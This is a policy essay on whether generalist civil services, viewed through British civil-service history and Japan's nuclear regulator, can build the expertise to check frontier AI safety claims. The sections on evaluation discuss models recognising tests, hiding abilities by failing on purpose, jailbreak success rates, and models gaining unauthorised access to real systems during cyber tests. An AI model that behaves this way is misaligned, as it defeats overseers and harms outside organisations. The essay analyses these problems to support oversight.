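# Can Generalist Civil Services Build Enough Technical Capacity to Oversee Frontier AI?

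## Generalist officials, specialists and the oversight of frontier AI

A generalist civil service is a permanent administration that recruits and promotes people for general ability and moves them between unrelated posts. The United Kingdom has the best-known example, and Japan's ministries also rotate their officials. A specialist works for government because of expertise in a technical field, such as machine learning or reactor engineering. Most governments employ both, but in the generalist tradition it is usually generalists who advise the minister, with specialists advising them.

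Governments with generalist civil services now have to take positions on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The developers that train these models hold most of the information about them and also vouch for their safety. An official with no technical training may have to decide whether to believe the developers.

### Why Britain chose the all-rounder

Before the 1850s, ministers and their allies filled many British government posts through patronage. Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan, who reported on the service in 1854, wrote that such jobs attracted "the unambitious, and the indolent or incapable", who could keep them by avoiding flagrant misconduct (quoted in Willis, 2019). Fear of disorder helped reform. Trevelyan later recalled that the continental revolutions of 1848 "gave us a shake" (cited by the historian Heather Ellis).

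The two men proposed replacing personal favour with competitive examinations. A Civil Service Commission began overseeing recruitment on merit in 1855, but according to the Civil Service blog's *Timeless values in an age of change* (2015), examination took about 15 years to become the main method of recruitment.

The reformers differed over what the examination should test. Thomas Macaulay, whose committee reported the same year on recruitment for India, favoured young men from Oxford and Cambridge who had studied nothing related to their future work. Northcote and Trevelyan saw possible advantages in newer, more relevant subjects such as geography and political economy. According to *The Civil Service* (1968), the report of the Fulton Committee's official inquiry, this difference faded as the two services grew. The result was the "all-rounder", a graduate who joined on leaving university,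 stayed for life, and ran the department with support from clerks and specialists.

The arrangement had benefits. Officials who won their posts by examination, and could expect to keep them, owed nothing to a patron and could serve a government of any party. Rotation helped with coordination. Northcote and Trevelyan had complained of a fragmented service in which each man knew only his own branch and picked up its prejudices. Someone who has worked in four departments has a fair idea of how the others will receive a proposal from one of them, and of what Parliament will ask about it. Even the Fulton Committee, which wanted fundamental change, accepted that frequent moves made administrators good at working the machinery of government, and it considered the service's integrity and impartiality beyond question.

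### The Fulton critique and the replies to it

By the 1960s the British government was siting airports, buying missiles and balancing nuclear power against coal. *The Administrators*, a Fabian Society pamphlet published before the Fulton Committee's inquiry, had argued that a civil service can be judged only by how well it suits the needs of its time. The committee concluded that Britain's civil service had stopped adapting to those needs.

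The committee criticised the service for still idealising the all-rounder, the "gifted layman" who could take a practical view of any problem regardless of its subject. It also complained that people in key posts rarely stayed longer than two or three years before moving, often to a very different area. It thought that administrators therefore advised on matters they only half understood and could miss what was at stake in their own decisions.

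Specialists had the opposite problem. The service sorted its staff into 47 general classes and more than 1,400 departmental ones, and a person's class determined which jobs were open to them. Scientists and engineers often sat in a separate hierarchy while a parallel group of generalists controlled policy and spending. An engineer could understand a project better than anyone else involved and still have little access to the discussion of whether to go ahead with it. The committee based its remedy on looking at the job first and then working out what skills it needs, a principle it admitted was almost banal.

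The government accepted the Fulton report's main recommendations and, broadly, its analysis, "though not every criticism it contains" (Hansard, 1968). The Spectator (1968) called the indictment "grossly exaggerated" and warned that an unsuccessful government could use it to blame officials for its own mistakes. In the Lords debate that July, one speaker agreed with most of the recommendations but objected to the tone (Hansard, *The Civil Service Fulton Committees*).

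The fullest reply came from a member of the committee, Lord Simey, who signed the report but entered a reservation to its first chapter. He argued that government needs both specialists and generalists, so the difficulty lies in the relations between them. In his view, cost-benefit analysis and similar techniques assist judgement but do not replace it. He added that administrators have to explain things to ministers and MPs who are not experts either, and that they can learn a subject after joining, as many in the Treasury had done with public finance. He also passed on a complaint that the service, which had 19 economists in 1963 and 106 in 1967, had hired them faster than it could use them.

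Simey had a point about the evidence. The first chapter names no decision that a generalist got wrong and a specialist would have got right, and for illustration it refers the reader to a study by a management consultancy group. But learning on the job takes years of work near the same subject, and the committee's complaint was that people in key posts did not get those years. Learning on the job is a still weaker defence where the subject changes within a single posting, as frontier AI does. Johanna Ballesteros (2025) makes this point in *Learning as infrastructure* against the sociologist Max Weber's older ideal of the competent official, arguing that skills acquired once, through education and training, suited a time of slower change.

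France divided technical and administrative work differently from Britain. The Fulton Committee saw France's model official as the *polytechnicien*, a graduate of the École polytechnique, the state engineering school, with skills in both a technical craft and administration. Graduates could join a state technical corps, such as the Corps des mines, and rise through it to senior posts. The committee found that Britain had developed no comparable body. Simey noted that the officials who remodelled the French service after the war also had the British administrative class much in mind. A technical corps brings the people who understand a finding closer to those who act on it, but it does not give them every technical skill. An engineer with a background in mines or bridges may be comfortable with mathematics but still have to learn how to test a language model.

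### Specialists in the UK service today

The civil service kept hiring economists despite Simey's worry about a glut. In March 2025 it had 2,910 of them, along with 1,140 operational researchers and 28,070 digital and data staff, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Statistics data browser* (2025). Digital and data staff made up about 5% of the total headcount of 549,660 given in the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Statistics* (2025). Their number has grown by 182% since March 2016, compared with 118% for policy officials, according to the Institute for Government's *Civil service staff numbers*. By June 2026 the whole service had 523,185 full-time equivalents.

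Ministers want one civil servant in ten to hold a technology or digital role by 2030. *Government Departments*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Ian Murray (2026), put the share at 5.2% in October 2025, up from 4.9% six months earlier. The October share was 5.7% when it included cyber and other digital roles that earlier counts had left out. If the share kept rising at the same pace from 5.7%, it would reach 10% in late 2032.

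It is unclear how many of these people could test an AI model. The government's digital graduate scheme trains delivery managers, user researchers and business analysts as well as software engineers and data scientists. Emran Mian (2026), permanent secretary of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), told the Public Accounts Committee in July 2026 that the government had no clear forecast of its demand for AI skills. The statistics are also rough. The Institute for Government's *What do civil servants do?* explains that officials report their own profession in an annual survey, so better reporting can look like growth.

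Headcounts also don't measure influence. The policy profession, the nearest modern counterpart to Fulton's administrators, made up 6.9% of all staff but 26% of senior civil servants, according to the Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026). Turnover, which counts people who leave the service or switch departments, fell from 12.7% in 2023/24 to 8.9% in 2024/25. The institute suspects that recruitment freezes explain part of the fall. No public data cover moves within a department, so officials may be changing subject as often as before.

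Many officials still feel that they must change jobs to gain a promotion or even a pay rise, although the digital and data profession now lets high performers earn more in the same role. Tom Sasse, then a researcher at the institute, said that "Whitehall favours generalists who move quickly" and that specialists can soon hit a "career ceiling", according to the FDA, the senior officials' union. This is one informed observer's judgement, but it is close to what the Fulton Committee found half a century earlier.

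### What officials have to judge

Overseers need this expertise to assess safety claims, which are developers' statements that a model, or the way they handle it, keeps a given risk acceptably low. For example, a developer might claim that its model gives a novice no meaningful help towards a biological weapon, or it might concede that the model could give such help but claim that safeguards prevent users from getting it. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the other.

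Much of that evidence comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its safeguards hold. A single evaluation seldom settles a claim, since a model may fail a dangerous task only because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few attempts. A safety case is a broader written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A good generalist can notice when a safety case's conclusion does not follow from its premises, but it takes a specialist to know whether a particular test could have detected the danger.

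Several governments have set up bodies for this work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside DSIT, has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models, according to DSIT (2026). CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models.

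### Secondment, in-house units and outsourcing

A government short of specialists can borrow them, employ them or have others do the work. Secondment is the temporary loan of a specialist to government from a company, university or other body. An in-house technical unit is a team of specialists whom government employs to do the technical work. Outsourcing means having a contractor, an independent evaluator or the regulated company itself do the checking.

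The arrangements differ in who keeps the knowledge when the work ends. Secondees take most of it back to their employers, contractors keep it, and an in-house unit retains it for as long as its staff stay. The UK government already relies heavily on outside labour for technology. In Civil Service World's *Growing digital profession will help government shed 7,000 contractors, Little tells MPs*, Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's chief operating officer, said that reaching the one-in-ten target would mean replacing 7,000 contractors and consultancy staff with civil servants, and could save up to £500 million a year.

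Whichever arrangement it uses, a government needs people on its own side who can tell good technical work from bad. A body that knows enough to specify, judge and reject technical work done by others is usually called an intelligent customer. Suppose a government hires an evaluator to find out whether a model can break into company networks. As an intelligent customer, it would decide beforehand which version of the model to test and which tools to give it. It would also send back a report that left out these details, the number of attempts the testers allowed or whether the safeguards were on. Officials without that knowledge could check whether the report was on time and within budget, but not whether the testing was sound.

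British specialists have worried about losing this ability for some time. In Prospect's *Don't underestimate role of intelligent customer*, from Sir Jeremy Heywood's time as cabinet secretary, a representative of the specialists' union responded to a minister who had praised generalists. The representative said members already saw the quality of advice under strain. A union has an interest in saying so, and members' reports do not measure how far the quality had declined. Ballesteros identifies a similar need in AI, arguing that not every official has to be a data scientist, but that the state does need people who know how to contract for AI systems, manage audits and govern the technology after buying it.

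### What counts as enough

Technical capacity is the staff, tools, computing power, access and authority that a government needs to test a safety claim and act on the result. A government has enough if it can identify a false or weak safety claim in time to act, without relying on the developer's word, and can defend its finding.

A developer's safety claim is false if the risk is higher than the developer says. It is weak if the evidence would look much the same whether the risk was high or low, which lay readers will usually find harder to spot. Officials must be able to verify the decisive facts themselves or through someone independent of the company, though in most cases they will still need its cooperation, since it holds the model and most of the records. Their findings are most useful before release, and a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it run) cannot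 take them back.

The requirement to defend the finding guards against rejecting sound safety claims. A government that rejected every claim would catch all the false ones, but it could not justify its decisions to a judge or to the developer's own scientists. These requirements oblige a government to connect its specialists to somebody with the power to act, which the Fulton Committee thought the British civil service had failed to do with its engineers. They do not oblige it to build frontier models or repeat every test that a developer has run.

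## What it takes to check a developer's safety claim

To check a safety claim, a government has to identify exactly what the developer is claiming and find the evidence behind it. It can then rerun or extend the tests, look for what they would miss, judge the argument as a whole and report what remains in doubt.

### Stating the claim

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not usually make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute. A reviewer therefore has to start by turning a general assurance into a statement that evidence could count against. The statement should name the model version, the safeguards in force, the people who will have access and the harm being considered.

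Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyber risk if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A tester has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how much protection makes a target "hardened". Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that early results were too strong to rule out the Critical level. Officials learned from this that OpenAI could not vouch for the model's limits, but not whether the model had reached the threshold.

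Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows another way to make a claim checkable. Its section on misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, splits Anthropic's case into eight claims. These include that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the misalignment it knows about will probably do little harm. A reviewer can then see which claims the conclusion depends on. But the overall rating is still only a word. Anthropic raised it from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An official would want to know what range of probabilities each word covers, and would also need to notice that the report covers only the period up to 15 July.

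### Four kinds of claim

Developers make four main kinds of safety claim, and a team that can check one may be unable to check another.

| Claim | Skills | Access | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Experts in the dangerous subject, and engineers who can get a model's best performance | The model with its safeguards off, plus the tools an attacker would have | High for long tasks, because each needs many attempts |
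| Its safeguards hold | People practised at getting round safeguards | The product as users receive it, plus details of its filters and account monitoring | Moderate, rising with automated attacks |
| It does not tend to misbehave | Alignment researchers and statisticians | Records of real use, details of training and, ideally, the model's internal workings | High, because millions of records may need screening |
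| The company's procedures work | Auditors and security engineers | Logs, incident records and staff | Low |

Developers often report how well their safeguards work as a percentage. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own collection of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The improvement is large, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give the attacker about an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts for suspicious patterns, so a specialist would test the whole system against a persistent attacker, using prompts that OpenAI had not collected.

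Procedures can fail even when the safeguard is sound. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that these filters did not run on 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Testers attacking the filters on the public product during that time could have found them excellent and still missed the gap. An auditor could have found it by comparing a list of every place the models were in use with a list of every place the filters were running.

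### Finding the evidence

A published risk report summarises records that stay with the company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has seen some of those records. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. For a review in March 2026, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A government reviewer would need at least as much information, whether or not it had a legal right to ask for it.

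Companies do not always know what their own records contain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The search found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff came across that set in August while assembling material for METR.

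Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. That review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is fairly strong evidence, but it depends on the first scan, because Claude did not review the other 98%. An outsider would have to understand how the company stores its transcripts and what an incident without a visible web address might look like to judge this evidence.

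### Rerunning and extending the tests

Rerunning a developer's test can reveal a mistake in the scoring, but it will repeat any weakness in the design. A government learns more by building its own test. AISI built Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated computer network that testers let a model attack). According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range tests whether a model, working alone, can find and exploit a way into a company network when the designers have not planted one.

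The range took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber defence body, reviewed the design. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards because it was measuring ability. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

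AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the result as a rapid advance since April, when a model first completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy was easier than a real target because nobody was defending the network during the attack and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The results are therefore better evidence about hardened networks that nobody is watching than about a company with an alert security team. They still support OpenAI's judgement that both models meet its Critical threshold, and a government reached that view with its own test.

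A single unaided break-in refutes a claim that a model cannot break in, but repeated failures do not prove it. If a model fails ten independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% level of confidence. A much lower rate would be enough for an attacker who can make a hundred attempts.

The difficulty of the test also matters. The security company Irregular examined GPT-6 Astra in September. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100% on short network attack tasks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models look similar on that measure, yet only one of them solved Zero Energy, and it did so in every completed run. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This may be compatible with AISI's finding, because the targets differed and "hardened" has no fixed meaning, but an official would need a specialist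 to compare the two set-ups before relying on either finding.

Results also depend on how much time and money the tester allows. AISI warned in July 2026 that cheap tests understate what models can do, and its later figures support this. If the testers had stopped each run after a day, they would have recorded GPT-6 Astra as failing at least half the time. With a limit of $100 a run, they would have recorded the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. The extra spending is small compared with the cost of staff, since a dozen GPT-6.2 Astra runs cost about $2,000 at the median price.

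The software around a model can matter as much as the budget. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which the consultancy had the models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. When Booz Allen added a cheap harness, software that gives a model tools and organises its work, the gap between the models closed. A government that had tested only the bare models would have cleared several that an attacker could cheaply make dangerous.

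Checking a claim about how much a model helps a person requires a comparison group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. Both attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set, compared with about 7% of the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

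The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence against a moderate effect. So few people finished in either group that a trial of this size would usually miss even a doubling of the completion rate. The trial came out in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. A government that waited for this kind of evidence on every model would nearly always receive it after release, so governments have to use faster, less direct tests and run an occasional trial to check whether those tests are predictive.

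### What the tests would miss

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which weakens evidence of good behaviour more than evidence of ability. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, though a model could also hide an ability by failing on purpose. But a model may behave well only when it suspects that someone is watching. METR (2026) made this problem its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In its August report, Anthropic also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

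Passing a safety test is much weaker evidence if a badly behaved model can recognise the test and behave well during it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave in real use. A well-behaved model always passes the test, and a badly behaved one passes 20% of the time when it does not recognise the test. If the badly behaved model never recognises the test, a pass lowers the reviewer's estimate from 10% to about 2%. If it recognises the test 90% of the time and always behaves well when it does, it passes 92% of the time, and a pass lowers the estimate only to about 9%.

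Bad behaviour in a test can also be ambiguous. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its transcripts, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that attacks a real company while believing it is simulated has made a different mistake from one that knows the company is real. Specialists have to read what the model wrote and did at each step to tell which happened, and sometimes they will still disagree.

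AISI had a related experience when it set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The exercise tested ability, and a tester who recorded only whether the model retrieved the data would have missed those actions, the most important result of the nine runs. A government that tests dangerous models needs staff who can contain them as well as measure their abilities. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access as standard.

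### Judging the argument

A reviewer can accept a developer's conclusion but reject the case for it. METR (2026) did this in May when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey of how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of that model or a less capable one causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating all of it.

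METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. A careful generalist could have caught the miscounted answer, but spotting the missing possibility required knowing how AI research is done.

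Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

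An official who noted only that METR had agreed would have missed the most useful part of the review. If a model is safe because it is not capable enough to do great harm, the finding does not carry over to a more capable model. Effective safeguards would also give some assurance about the next model. In the terms used earlier, the reviewers judged the claim probably true but weak.

The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Officials who had only the public report could not have corrected for this, however expert they were.

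### Reporting what remains in doubt

A useful finding gives the official the test details that an intelligent customer would insist on, along with a list of what the reviewers could not examine. AISI's Zero Energy results meet much of this standard, because the institute said clearly that the safeguards were off and that the results do not apply to the models in public use. A finding should also include a date or event after which someone needs to look again.

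It helps to assess a model's risk separately from whether it has crossed a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A minister deciding how closely to watch the next model needs both findings, because the first alone would be reassuring and the second alone might cause alarm.

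Confidential evidence makes reporting harder. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive access but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe them in general terms. It found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for reviewers who had seen it in full.

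Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop while the public has to rely on opaque judgement. A government can ease this problem by letting its own specialists read the confidential version, but it then has to defend its decision and may be unable to show the best evidence for it. Readers should also know who could have blocked a finding. Anthropic had the right to veto the misalignment review, although it made no redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered several companies, none of which had a right to approve it.

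### Can AI assistants replace expert judgement?

AI already does much of the work of checking safety claims. No human team could have read the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed for Anthropic, and models can also write test software and summarise long documents. It is less clear whether a government short of specialists could let a model decide which evidence is convincing.

Models have so far done poorly at judging AI safety research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of research proposals and asked them to pick the better one in each. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. If each pair counts once, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95 trials out of 100, so the best model's result is hard to distinguish from guessing. Sarah Wang reran the study in November with newer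 models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two of them scored near chance and one scored below it.

The study does not prove that models would judge safety cases badly. Choosing between research proposals differs from reviewing a safety case, although both depend on seeing which evidence would settle a question. The experts' labels are also opinions, and people matched them only about three-quarters of the time. But a government that wanted to rely on models would need some evidence that they judge safety cases well, and the rerun showed no sign that newer models are getting better at choosing between proposals.

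Independence is also a problem when AI does the checking. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, although Claude was one of the models assessed. A government could use another developer's model, but that model might have similar blind spots, and its developer would be a competitor with an interest in the outcome. For now, it makes sense for AI to search, draft and run tests while specialists check samples of its work and make the final judgement.

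### How many specialists this takes

A rough calculation shows what drives the number of staff. The figures below are an illustration and do not describe any real institute:

- Developers release 12 models a year that are worth testing.
- The government tests each one in four risk areas: cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, misalignment, and automated AI research.
- Each test takes ten person-weeks, including preparation, analysis and writing up.
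- Each specialist has 42 working weeks a year after holidays, sickness and training.
- Each risk area needs one major new testing tool a year, which takes five people 20 weeks to build.

Testing takes 12 × 4 × 10 = 480 person-weeks, or about 11 specialists at 42 person-weeks each. Building tools takes 4 × 5 × 20 = 400 person-weeks, or between nine and ten more. The total is 880 person-weeks, or about 21 specialists.

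| Scenario | Testing (person-weeks) | Tool-building (person-weeks) | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 480 | 400 | 21 |
| Releases double | 960 | 400 | 32 |
| Releases double and tools wear out twice as fast | 960 | 800 | 42 |
| Releases double and AI halves the time per test | 480 | 400 | 21 |

Doubling the number of releases raises the total by about half, because the same tools serve more models. This is true only while the tools remain hard enough to be informative. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to stay hard enough for much longer than it did. If faster releases also mean faster progress, the third scenario is more realistic than the second.

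Yearly averages also understate the staff needed in the busiest weeks. AISI tested the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra over four days, from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model within about a week. If two developers gave the government the same month to test their new models, the testing alone would take 20 people, nearly twice the yearly average. The government could keep spare staff for such periods, test fewer risk areas or accept that some results will arrive after release.

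The calculation leaves out managers, security staff, the people who explain findings to ministers, and most of the work of auditing a company's procedures. Auditing can take a lot of work even for one developer. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that since 15 October, Anthropic has given a team of six from METR nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has. AISI's technical staff of over 100 therefore seems less ample, particularly as the institute also does research.

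A virologist cannot do the work of someone who attacks computer networks, so a staff of 21 spread over four risk areas has only about five people for each. Two resignations in the same month could leave a government unable to check one kind of claim at all, even though it had lost less than a tenth of its staff.

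## Careers and job rotation: the experience of nuclear regulators

A government can lose expertise even if none of its experts resign, by moving them to other work just as they become useful. Japan did this at its nuclear regulator in the decade before the 2011 Fukushima accident. Britain's nuclear inspectors stayed in their field, but civil service pay made it hard to hire enough of them.

### Short postings in Japan

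In January 2001 Japan set up the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. NISA began with 625 staff. It also covered industrial safety, so its leaders sometimes had to turn from reactors to an accident with gas water heaters. The nuclear safety staff grew from about 140 to about 260, about 100 of whom worked near the plants.

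NISA hired some specialists in mid-career, most often engineers from nuclear industry suppliers and members of the armed forces who knew about disaster response. Its other officials were general ministry staff. The ministry moved them every two or three years to find out what each was good at, even when their posts required experience of nuclear regulation. It tried to promote people who showed an aptitude for the work, but few had much time to develop it.

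Rotation had two respectable purposes. Under a 2009 Cabinet policy, ministries were to give officials varied experience and avoid the harm that can come from keeping one person in the same post for a long time. An inspector who has dealt with the same company for 15 years may know its plants very well but be reluctant to cause it trouble.

But nuclear regulation is slow, so a company can often wait for rotating officials to move on. If officials serve for two and a half years each and arrive at even intervals, the average official has been in post for only 15 months. Japan took more than five years, from 2001 to 2006, to revise its earthquake guidelines for reactors. NISA then asked operators to check their existing plants against the new guidelines. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, put off its final report until 2016, according to the *10-year Investigation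 Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022), a follow-up study by the Japanese think tank Asia Pacific Initiative. An official who sent the request in 2006 could have been four postings away by the time the answer was due.

NISA relied for much of its technical work on the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), a separate public body with about 400 staff that the government had set up in 2003. JNES gave the ministry access to people who stayed in the field, but it did not make NISA's own officials better at judging their advice. NISA's officials were sometimes too busy to attend the international meetings where regulators discuss safety standards, so JNES staff went in their place, and the officials missed one of the easier ways to learn how other countries regulated nuclear plants.

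Short postings were not the only thing that made long-term work difficult at NISA. The agency spent much of its first decade responding to incidents, including TEPCO's falsified inspection records, a fatal pipe rupture at another company's plant and a plant fire started by an earthquake. A study group on making better use of risk estimates began work in 2005, stopped in November 2006 when more falsified records came to light, and did not resume until September 2010. Even officials with 20 years' experience would have struggled to do long-term work under these conditions.

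In 2007, reviewers from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that sets nuclear safety standards, warned the Japanese government that postings of two to three years were unlikely to give officials enough time to build their regulatory and technical skills. They suggested that NISA consider other rotation patterns, particularly for senior managers. The IAEA was due to return in February 2010 to see what had changed, but NISA asked for a delay, citing its workload, and had not issued a new invitation when the accident happened.

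### What the Fukushima inquiries found

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded Fukushima Daiichi and cut off the power needed to cool its reactors. Three reactors melted down, and at the peak of the evacuation 160,000 people had left their homes. Inquiries by parliament, the government and a private foundation all criticised the regulator. Their criticisms covered two different faults, a lack of independence and a lack of competence.

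The parliamentary inquiry, known as NAIIC, concentrated on independence. In a passage that the Asia Pacific Initiative quotes, it described "an unhealthy relationship" in which regulators and operators worked together, where their interests matched, to avoid lawsuits that might shut down existing reactors. This is usually called regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The government's inquiry also wanted the safety regulator separated from any organisation that could unduly influence its decisions.

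The government's inquiry recommended that the regulator have staff whose specialist knowledge matched the operators'. The private inquiry called for an end to the "2-3 year transfer problem" and for people who would make safety regulation their life's work.

Lack of expertise and capture are hard to tell apart from outside. An official who cannot check a company's calculation has to trust it, and will look captured even if he has no wish to please the company. NISA's review of the operators' preparations for severe accidents shows how this could happen. By 2004 it had reviewed estimates of the probability of core damage at all 52 existing reactors, and it accepted the preparations where that probability was below a set value. The Asia Pacific Initiative explains that the estimates covered equipment failure and human error but left out earthquakes and tsunamis, because Japan had too little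 reliable data on them. American analysts had been including such events since the 1980s.

A generalist could confirm that each figure was below the limit, but a regulator needed some knowledge of the subject to see that the figures left out what might be the largest danger, and some independence to insist on dealing with it. An expert regulator under the industry's influence might have noticed the gap and kept quiet.

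It is less certain that better careers would have prevented the accident. In 2002 an official panel of earthquake scientists concluded that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where there was no record of one. Other scientists thought that such earthquakes happened only in particular areas, and hardly anyone expected one as large as the magnitude 9 earthquake of 2011. No regulator could have settled this dispute, but a good one might have accepted the seismologist Kunihiko Shimazaki's argument that the historical record was too short to rule the danger out. The claim that Fukushima was safe from a large tsunami was weak, in the sense used earlier for AI, whether or not anyone could show that it was false.

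NISA also lacked the legal power to act on such a doubt. It could ask the owner of an existing reactor to meet a new standard, but could not compel the owner to do so. Longer postings or a separate building would not have given it that power.

The IAEA reviewers who correctly warned about short postings in 2007 also judged NISA to be effectively independent, largely because the law required the minister to put safety ahead of promotion. NAIIC examined how regulators and companies had behaved and reached almost the opposite conclusion. Visiting experts can find out from personnel records how long officials stay in post, but they can learn little about capture from reading a statute.

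### The new regulator

Japan abolished NISA in September 2012 and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The government had first proposed an agency inside the Environment Ministry, but the opposition parties insisted on a commission that no minister could direct. Five commissioners lead the NRA, and the chair serves a fixed five-year term with strong protection against dismissal. The NRA can apply new standards to existing reactors and order the shutdown of any that do not comply.

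The founding law also bars NRA staff, as a rule, from moving to government offices that promote nuclear power, although it allowed exceptions in unavoidable cases for the first five years. An official who expects to work for the energy ministry in two years has a reason not to upset it, and the rule largely removes that reason. The rule doesn't directly increase expertise, and it may make recruitment harder, because a small specialist body has fewer senior posts to offer than a large ministry.

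The main reform to build expertise came in March 2014, when Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) absorbed the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES) and grew to about 1,000 staff. The people who did the technical analysis now worked for the organisation that made the decisions. The NRA could gain the technical staff it lacked in one step only because another public body already employed them.

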